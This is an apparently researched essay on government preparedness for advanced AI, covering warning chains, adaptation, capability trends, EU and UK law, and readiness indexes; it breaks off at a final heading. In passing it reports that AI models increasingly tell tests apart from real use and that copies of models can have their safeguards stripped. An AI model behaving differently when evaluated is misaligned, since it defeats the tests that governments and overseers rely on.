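# Whether governments are prepared for advanced AI, and who should warn and advise them

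## What it means for a society to be prepared for advanced AI

Preparedness for advanced AI is the ability of a society, especially its government, to notice, understand and respond to developments in artificial intelligence before or as they cause harm. The term comes from disaster planning. The United Nations disaster agency, UNDRR, defines it in *Preparedness* (2017) as the knowledge and capacities that governments, organisations and individuals use to anticipate, respond to and recover from likely, imminent or current disasters. In practice, that means contingency plans, stockpiles, training and field exercises, supported by laws and budgets.

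This definition fits AI awkwardly, because nobody can say with much confidence which AI disasters are likely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. It also points out that Britain anticipated roughly the right disaster, with an influenza pandemic at the top of its national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations still failed against COVID-19 because planners had not anticipated a disease that people without symptoms could pass on. Preparing for AI therefore has to mean more than planning for the incident officials consider most probable.

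Many experts doubt that governments are close to ready for advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" in a statement released with the panel's first report (United Nations, 2026). Judging whether he is right requires defining some terms.

### The basic terms

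Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, answering scientific questions and producing images. The official definition comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which describes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that meet this definition change as the technology improves. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does, but it can still do any damage it could do then.

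State capacity is the staff, money, legal powers and organisation that a government has for carrying out its decisions. A government capability is narrower. It is one specific thing the government can do in response to an event. Mengesha and colleagues describe each capability by pairing a function with a target, so "contain" paired with "deployment" means the government can contain the deployment of a model. An example in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, is the ability to shut down a data centre quickly. Officials would have to know where the data centre is, have the legal power to order the shutdown, and reach someone on site who will carry it out.

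A state can have plenty of capacity and still lack a capability it needs in an emergency. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the country's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, has more than 100 technical specialists. Yet in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment as one of ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

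Developers know far more about their models than the governments overseeing them do, a gap called information asymmetry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the information that developers mostly keep private, including what data they trained a model on, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of their own tests. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so outsiders may be studying models that the companies have already surpassed.

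Even with full disclosure, governments would lack some of the information they need, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may entrench a useless rule, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may act too late.

### Using AI and preparing for it

A ministry can adopt AI well in its daily work and still be unprepared. Its staff may use AI to draft letters and screen claims for fraud, yet none of them may know whom to call when an attacker uses AI to lock the payment system.

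*The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had confirmed that a cyberattack, probably made with AI tools, had hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry with the country's largest budget. Burnham proposed a rapid review of cyber defences in every department.

Adopting AI is itself hard work. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) describes public bodies under pressure to use AI for efficiency, inspection and fraud detection. Citing earlier research, Xavier argues that an organisation benefits only if it also changes its routines, structure and lines of accountability. This work presumably falls to the same managers and technical staff who would have to plan for emergencies.

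Narayan's statement of October 2026 shows that a government can be much further ahead in adopting AI than in preparing for it. In two pilot programmes, British officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 departments. But Narayan could report only "first steps" towards a plan for how government should respond when AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) cause serious harm. The pilots also improve preparedness, since a department with fewer vulnerabilities in its software is harder to attack, but they don't settle who takes charge when an agent does damage.

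### Five steps from knowledge to action

Knowledge about AI protects people only if it reaches someone who can use it. This takes five steps: someone notices a development, they tell the government, the government checks the report, someone with authority decides what to do, and an agency carries out the decision. A hypothetical example shows what each step requires.

An engineer runs a security test on a new model three weeks before her company is due to release it. The model finds an unknown flaw in software that many water companies use to control their pumps, then writes a program that exploits it. She repeats the test and gets the same result.

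She noticed because her test happened to include that kind of software. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If she had tested something else, an attacker might have been the first to learn of the flaw, and the officials able to help would have had nothing to act on until the pumps stopped.

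Next, the company has to tell the government, whose testers and ministers can't act on the test result until someone reports it. The company may hesitate because of its release date, its competitors or the likely headlines. If it stays silent, the engineer could go to the authorities herself, at some risk to her job. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had neither mandatory incident reporting nor sufficient protection for whistleblowers. It may also be unclear whom to tell. To solve this in the United States, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a "coordinator" that would collect evidence of dangerous abilities from whoever finds them and pass the noteworthy reports to those who can defend against them.

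Suppose the company does report it. A government institute then has to reproduce the result, which requires the model itself and people who understand both AI and pump controls. British testers get models early only because companies agree to it; Narayan described weeks of talks with AI companies and the US government to retain that access. A government that cannot check the result has to rely on the company's word. The company may have understated the danger, or exaggerated it because a frightening ability also advertises a powerful product. If the alarm is false, water companies might run their pumps by hand for two weeks unnecessarily, and would probably take the next warning less seriously.

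The institute confirms the flaw on the sixth day. It has no power to give orders, so someone else must decide whether to ask the company to delay the release, order it to, warn the water companies privately or tell the public. The digital ministry, the cybersecurity agency and the water regulator could each claim responsibility, and each can reasonably assume that another is handling the problem. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments can settle these questions beforehand by imagining a scenario and working out who would spot it, which agency would take charge, whose advice that agency would need and what legal powers it would need. Without this planning, the release date can pass before any of the three agencies acts on a verified warning.

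A prepared society must also be able to carry out its response. If a minister decides that every water company must repair its software within ten days, the agency in charge needs a list of the companies affected, a supplier able to write the repair and engineers to install it, including at small utilities that employ no programmers. Without these, the minister's decision will have little practical effect.

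Disaster planners reached a similar conclusion about storms and floods. UNDRR's *Early warning system* describes four linked components, including warnings from an official source and preparedness to respond to them, and cautions that a failure in one could cause the whole system to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps works 90% of the time and that failures at different steps are unrelated. The whole chain then works with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Making the government's testers infallible raises this only to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Adding a second, independent route for noticing and reporting, such as outside researchers who also test the model, helps more. At least one of the two routes then delivers a warning about 96% of the time, and the whole chain works about 70% of the time. In practice, failures are usually related, because a government that has neglected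 one step has probably neglected others. Some dangers can also be handled without all five steps. For instance, the company could postpone the release and call the software supplier itself.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

What an agency can usefully do about a danger from AI depends on how far it has developed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Measures aimed at the first two stages change what AI can do or who can get it. Adaptation covers measures at the later stages, which take the AI as given and reduce the damage it does.

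Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds, and their example of AI-generated fakes in an election shows all of them.

| Kind of adaptation | What it does | Example: AI fakes in an election |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Makes the harmful use harder or more costly | Social media platforms demand proof that a human is behind each new account |
| Defend | Accepts that the use will happen and limits the initial harm | Records of when a camera took a picture and who edited it help voters recognise genuine material |
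| Remedy | Accepts the initial harm and limits what follows | Impartial investigators examine the vote and, in extreme cases, the government reruns it |

The remedy has precedents in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia, which have all rerun votes. In the water pump example, delaying the release would restrict who can get the ability, repairing the software would be a defence, and delivering bottled water would be a remedy.

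Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation mainly because control at the source gets harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The more people who can build a given model, the more people a government would have to supervise. Anyone who holds a copy of a model can often strip out its safeguards cheaply, and thieves can steal models. Restrictions also reduce the benefits of AI. A model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

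Bernardi and colleagues, however, offer their examples of adaptation as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim that any of them works. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective such measures are against AI risks. Adaptation also leaves much of the burden with water companies, schools and voters, who did not build the model. Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that some damage may be permanent, and a remedy can't undo that. To prevent such damage, a society has to act earlier, usually on weaker evidence.

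Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at adapting, which means it repeatedly identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. For Bengio and colleagues, a resilient society resists a shock, absorbs it, recovers and then adapts, so they use "adapt" only for changes that make the next shock less damaging.

### Who could warn and advise

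Most ministers cannot notice or check developments in AI themselves, so they depend on advisers. Some of the most important advisory bodies date back to a meeting on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the British government brought about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park. At the meeting, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, pledging to develop public sector capability and a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

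The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, and that companies at the summit agreed to let it test their models before release. The British government also commissioned Bengio to chair the first international report on the science of AI safety. The testing commitments were voluntary, and several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that UK AISI's work still depended on voluntary cooperation.

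Government institutes such as UK AISI and its American counterpart employ their own specialists and answer to ministers, but see only what companies show them. The companies know the most about their models, but also have the most to lose from bad news about them. Bengio's International AI Safety Reports and the UN's 40-member scientific panel summarise what researchers know for many governments at once. Independent researchers at universities and non-profits answer to neither ministers nor shareholders, but seldom have the money or computing power to study frontier models as closely as the companies do.

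## Whether governments are too slow, and whether slowness is a fault

The complaint that governments lag behind AI rests on four premises:

1. AI changes fast.
2. Law changes slowly.
3. The difference in speed causes harm.
4. Faster or better-informed government would reduce the harm.

Most of the attention goes to how fast AI changes and how slowly governments act, but that difference alone doesn't show that governments are too slow. Traffic law changes more slowly than car design, and this mostly does no damage, because a speed limit applies to next year's cars as well as this year's. Whether AI is different depends on the kind of harm and on what a faster government would do.

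### How fast AI is changing

The usual evidence for the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, counting only successful attempts. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

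In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months.

If a legislature takes two years to pass a bill, horizons would grow roughly a hundredfold in that time at 3.6 months per doubling (about 6.7 doublings), and about elevenfold at seven months per doubling (about 3.4). Even the slower rate would take models from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill more than a working day.

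Neither figure means that AI becomes a hundred times, or eleven times, as capable or as dangerous. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), cautioned that people often overstate its precision. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons also vary enormously between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. METR's standard tasks all have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and none requires working with colleagues or knowing an organisation's history.

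A 50% success rate is also too low for a lot of serious work, and some tasks are worth giving to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. An attacker may accept a lower rate, since a failed attempt may do them little harm. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 87.5%. In practice, retrying helps less than that. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

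Analyses differ on how far the trend can be trusted. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of the trend with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Naam derived the extrapolations from a separate index of benchmark scores, so the comparison isn't a direct test of METR's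 measurements. Both analyses could be right if progress is steady on tidy tasks and slower on untidy ones.

METR's November update included some untidy tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, though newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. So AI is changing fast, at least at work with checkable answers. This includes finding and exploiting software flaws, which is enough to worry a government even if models remain poor at planning research.

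### How slowly law changes

The European Union's AI Act, which covers everything from hiring software to frontier models, took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement against frontier model developers.

| Date | Stage of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | The European Parliament and the member states agree on its main terms |
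| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, start to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |

Even on METR's older seven-month trend, that interval contains nine doublings, or about 500-fold growth. The Commission's new powers are substantial. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

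Other parts of the Act may take longer. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the latest date would be August 2028.

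A faster EU would not necessarily have produced a better AI Act. The 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators added such rules during negotiations. If they had finished in eighteen months, Europe would have had an AI law that left out the models people now worry about most. Having a law in force also does not guarantee that officials learn what they need to know. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, perhaps partly because the Act's reporting duty is unclear.

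Britain has no dedicated AI law. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

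The reason for this order is that the leading developers are American and Chinese, and a British statute has limited force against a company that can withhold its models from Britain, or against a model that anyone can download. But ministers now lack the power to halt a deployment, and a compact would not in itself give it to them. If the talks last until the end of 2027 and METR's current trend continues, AI time horizons will by then be about twelve times as long as when Burnham announced the talks.

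Statutes are among the slowest tools governments have, however. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, without waiting for a bill. Existing law can also apply to new technology. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the US communications regulator announced that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI voices. Laws against fraud and hacking likewise apply whatever tool the offender uses. But such laws mostly work after the damage is done, and they need a culprit the authorities can find. They seldom give officials the right to see test results for an unreleased model.

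### Acting too early or too late

The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies, workers and customers have adapted to the technology, and changing its course is slow and expensive.

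The evidence dilemma is mainly about what a government knows, whereas Collingridge's dilemma is also about what it can still do. For example, a government could have perfect evidence that a downloadable model is dangerous and still be unable to recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Rules that come too early also have drawbacks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gives American examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making information online. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the encryption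 rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The bomb-making bill is also an argument for slow procedure. By the time it passed, it had been narrowed to cover only people who had knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. Delay gives opponents time to point out that a bill is too broad, while an emergency order avoids much of that scrutiny.

Governments could ease the dilemma by deciding early and acting later. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers, in which officials agree in advance that tighter controls or a suspension will take effect automatically if a model shows a particular ability or incidents follow a particular pattern. Xavier also wants officials to review their arrangements on a fixed cycle, such as every six months. At METR's current rate, horizons would grow about threefold in six months, which is much easier to keep up with than a hundredfold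 change. The scheme hasn't been tried yet, and a trigger is useless if nobody runs the test that would set it off.

Governments could also build up their abilities before deciding what rules to make. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may have too little time to prepare. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favour some preparation now, although they are unsure how much automated research will speed up AI or whether it will pose severe risks. This seems right for measures such as hiring experts and rehearsing emergencies, which stay useful if progress slows, whereas a restriction is mostly a burden if the danger it targets never appears.

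### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest case against hurrying in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and because they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies.

They distinguish four stages that the term "AI progress" lumps together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations gradually rearrange their work to benefit from them. Time horizons and other benchmarks mostly track the first stage. Each of the others has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, the productivity gains from electric power in factories were still hard to find in the statistics. The gains came when owners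 redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main example compares AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better performance yielded better data. AlphaZero needed only hours because losing a practice game hurts nobody, while cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other high-stakes uses to progress more like self-driving cars. They also distrust exam results as evidence of usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards remembering the law, which language models do well, more than the judgement that legal practice requires.

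If this is right, a hundredfold rise in time horizons during a legislative process need not alarm anyone. Most harms and benefits would arise when people put AI to use, which would happen slowly enough for ordinary lawmaking to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and invest in resilience. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a 2025 follow-up, adds that institutions should react nimbly to effects nobody could foresee.

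In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restricting AI models would work. Controls on nuclear weapons are at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. To enforce restrictions, a government would have to license releases and limit downloadable models, then tighten the rules as the technology spread.

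Kapoor and Narayanan prefer the approach that worked for earlier hacking tools. For years, anyone has been able to get programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders could use them too, and had better access to their own systems, so the tools became a standard part of security work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they expect the AI transition to be rough too.

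### How the argument holds up in 2026

Some replies are compatible with much of this case. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from anything before it. That may be true, but a slow transformation would still give legislatures time. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that society needn't prepare for risks that aren't yet immediate. Legislators don't need a forecast to act on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, and a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues more narrowly that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws on these harms.

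On jobs, the evidence so far mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Even the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted in 2026 that the American economy looked much as one would expect if AI were a normal technology. Unemployment was below 5% when they replied to him in May.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that deliberate misuse is different. A lag is much more likely to be harmful here than in the labour market, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a procurement committee. Slow diffusion could even make matters worse, since the organisations that need new defences are often slow to adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, probably made with AI tools, shows that large ministries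 are exposed too.

The normal-technology view also has an explicit limit. In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. Four months later, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

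A doubled pace is well short of a runaway process, and the slower growth that Naam found inside OpenAI is evidence against acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Still, the assessment is directly relevant to Narayanan's condition, and a government relying on decades of gradual change should want to know whether that condition is about to stop holding.

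Waiting for clearer evidence would be easier to defend if governments were using the time to build resilience. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and says that institutions need serious reforms. Building resilience also demands more of a government than imposing restrictions does. The US president can restrict a few companies by executive order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities takes legislation, money, early warnings and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the federal government is bad at this kind of work. By May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing requirements, which they and many of their opponents support.

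## What country rankings and reviews say about readiness

Kapoor and Narayanan's low opinion of the US federal government is hard to reconcile with the Government AI Readiness Index 2025, the best-known measure of readiness. The index ranks the United States first among 195 countries, followed by France, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled it for Oxford Insights, a British firm that works with governments on AI.

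### How an index turns facts into a rank

To build an index, researchers collect facts about every country, called indicators, such as whether it has a national AI strategy or how many people have mobile internet. They convert each indicator to a common scale, usually 0 to 100, and average related indicators into scores for a few broad categories, often called pillars. They give each pillar a weight, multiply each country's pillar scores by those weights, and add up the results. They then rank the countries by their totals.

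The choice of weights is a judgement about what matters, and it can determine how countries rank. The example below shows this for Britain and the United Arab Emirates, using two of Oxford Insights' pillars and hypothetical weights.

| | Britain | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Public sector adoption | 68.9 | 97.3 |
| Resilience | 83.3 | 43.2 |
| Total with 70% on adoption, 30% on resilience | 73.2 | 81.0 |
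| Total with 30% on adoption, 70% on resilience | 79.0 | 59.4 |

The Emirates lead if adoption has more than about 59% of the weight; otherwise Britain does. In the actual index, a plain average of the six pillars would give Australia 79.6 and China 77.2. But China ranks eighth and Australia ninth, so the pillars evidently don't count equally.

Mistakes in the data can also reorder countries. Oxford Insights published the 2025 index in December, then replaced it in January because scores and ranks were wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the December figures, which ranked Indonesia 42nd and the Philippines 49th. In the corrected version, Indonesia is 46th and the Philippines 43rd.

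### What the Oxford index measures

Until 2024 the index assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. It has 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

Much of this concerns digital services and the wider economy. For example, public sector adoption covers how well a government delivers services online, and Estonia scores 99.6 on it. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the infrastructure data in the 2024 edition included mobile connectivity and a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Mobile coverage is very important for putting tax returns online but matters little for dealing with a dangerous frontier model. Supercomputers are more relevant because testing models takes computing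 power, but only if the government's testers can use them.

Resilience is the pillar closest to preparedness. Iida and colleagues define it as managing the social, economic and environmental challenges of widespread AI, which includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national security. Britain scores 83.3, behind only Denmark and France. Yet British ministers lack the power to halt a model's deployment, so a country can score highly and still have a serious gap in its emergency powers.

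The policy capacity scores are even harder to read as evidence about frontier AI. Egypt, Serbia, Britain and Australia all have the maximum of 100, while the United States has 92.5. This pillar covers whether a government has a clear national policy, commits resources to it and cooperates internationally. A government can do all of that with an AI strategy devoted to farming and health care.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* uses a narrower measure, which scores how prepared central governments are to use AI strategically and responsibly. The scores rely on governments' answers to a survey. There is no 2025 data for Germany or for the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, because neither country took part.

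### Measures aimed at safety

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from research institutes in Beijing, scores 40 countries in six areas: the dangers they face, their AI safety institutions, their laws and policies, their research, their participation in international activities, and their planning for threats to humanity's survival (existential risk). It includes little on public services. The United States leads with 76.0, followed by Britain with 74.6 and China with 72.7.

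Denmark, which has the highest resilience score in the Oxford index, comes 37th with 19.1. It had no national AI safety institute when the Beijing researchers collected their data, and it had joined none of the ten international activities they counted. These included the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed but Denmark did not sign separately.

Counting institutions can also mislead. Argentina took part in none of the ten activities either, but it ranks 13th, probably because it is one of nine countries listed as having a safety institution. This is its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, and the source cited is a government announcement about tools for fighting cybercrime. That work is useful, but it is quite different from testing frontier models.

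The index's starkest result is in its existential risk pillar, where the researchers found no government strategy in any of the 40 countries. Government strategy makes up 60% of the pillar's score. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gave to companies in 2024. Britain receives Google DeepMind's grade, a D, although the company's parent is American.

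Company grades are a poor measure of government readiness. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), ranked the French company Mistral last, even though the EU is a leader in AI safety regulation.

The most detailed assessment so far is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group convened by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. It covers 24 countries and divides readiness into six dimensions, 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no checks. It gives each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on every indicator, but does not add up the tiers or rank the countries.

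The tiers depend on combinations of evidence. For incident reporting, a country reaches Tier A if it has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a real incident. A country with only the channel or only the duty gets Tier B. Tier S requires everything in Tier A, plus a formal way of passing reports between institutions or to the public, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database.

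Researchers used news stories only as leads and based their judgements on primary sources such as laws and official notices. A rule had to mention AI explicitly, and adopting one did not count as carrying it out. These standards avoid giving credit for good intentions, but they can also deny credit to a government that handles AI incidents competently under ordinary cybersecurity law.

The group treats Tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Its results correspond roughly to the five steps from knowledge to action.

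| Step | Closest indicator | Countries in Tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a development | Monitoring of risks | About two-thirds |
| Tell the government | Incident reporting | About a quarter |
| Check the report | Adversarial testing and evaluation | Under 40% |
| Decide what to do | Coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Carry out the decision | Control over deployment | About a fifth |
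| | Emergency response and review | About 40% |

Governments do best at setting up monitoring and coordination, and worst at getting reports from people with relevant knowledge and at stopping a deployment. This finding is more useful than a rank because it identifies what a government would have to fix.

Some of the figures should be read with care, however. The testing indicator counts published results from companies as well as public bodies, so a country can score well because a developer tests its own models. For deployment control, Tier A requires that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted something since 2024. A government that has the power but has had no occasion to use it does not qualify. The researchers also caution that a "no" means only that they found no evidence.

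### Why the rankings disagree

If the indexes measured the same thing well, they would rank countries similarly. *Are We Ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, compared seven leading indexes and found average correlations of only 33–47%, where 100% means that two indexes' scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0% means that they have no straight-line relationship. At 47%, one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in another.

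The averages hide big differences. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives an average of 47% for five indexes and 33% when two more, on AI governance and responsible AI, are included. The correlation between Oxford Insights' 2023 index and one from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was 0.93. The correlation between Stanford University's index of AI activity and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which focuses on human rights, was −0.44, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. India ranked fourth on Stanford's index and 65th on the IMF's.

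Levy Yeyati offers five explanations:

- The compilers define readiness differently. Some mean the ability to build AI, others the ability to use it or to cope with its effects.
- They count what is easy to count, such as patents, published strategies and documents in English.
- Their data are often years old, and from different years.
- They apply the same yardstick to rich and poor countries.
- Their choices reflect political views about what good AI development looks like, and governments respond by pursuing whatever earns points.

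The rankings disagree partly because the indexes define readiness differently, which is the least worrying reason. An index of research and an index of rights ought to produce different rankings. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because even the innovation and research parts of six indexes have an average correlation of only 58%. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing indexes that cover different countries. Stanford's index covers 36 countries and the IMF's more than 170, so each pair of indexes has a different set of countries in common, and Levy Yeyati warns against comparing such correlations directly.

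Agreement between indexes doesn't prove that they are accurate. Levy Yeyati found that national income, together with whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean, explains 39% of the variation in Oxford's scores and 43% in the IMF's. The two indexes may agree so closely partly because both give higher scores to rich, well-run countries.

The evidence that governments chase rankings is mostly anecdotal. Levy Yeyati admits this about the example of Latin American states that published strategies in English with hardly any budget to implement them. Saudi Arabia, though, stated in its 2024 data and AI strategy that it aimed to rank among the world's top 15 countries in AI.

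News stories can also misreport the figures behind a ranking. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* presented the country's place in the *Global Index for AI Safety* as a sign of major strides, and reported that Saudi Arabia contributed 8.3% of all AI safety research published globally. In the index, 8.3% is the share of Saudi Arabia's own AI papers that concern safety. The country produced 217 of the roughly 33,000 safety papers counted, or about 0.7%, so an official who read only the news story would overestimate its contribution about twelvefold.

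### A judgement in words

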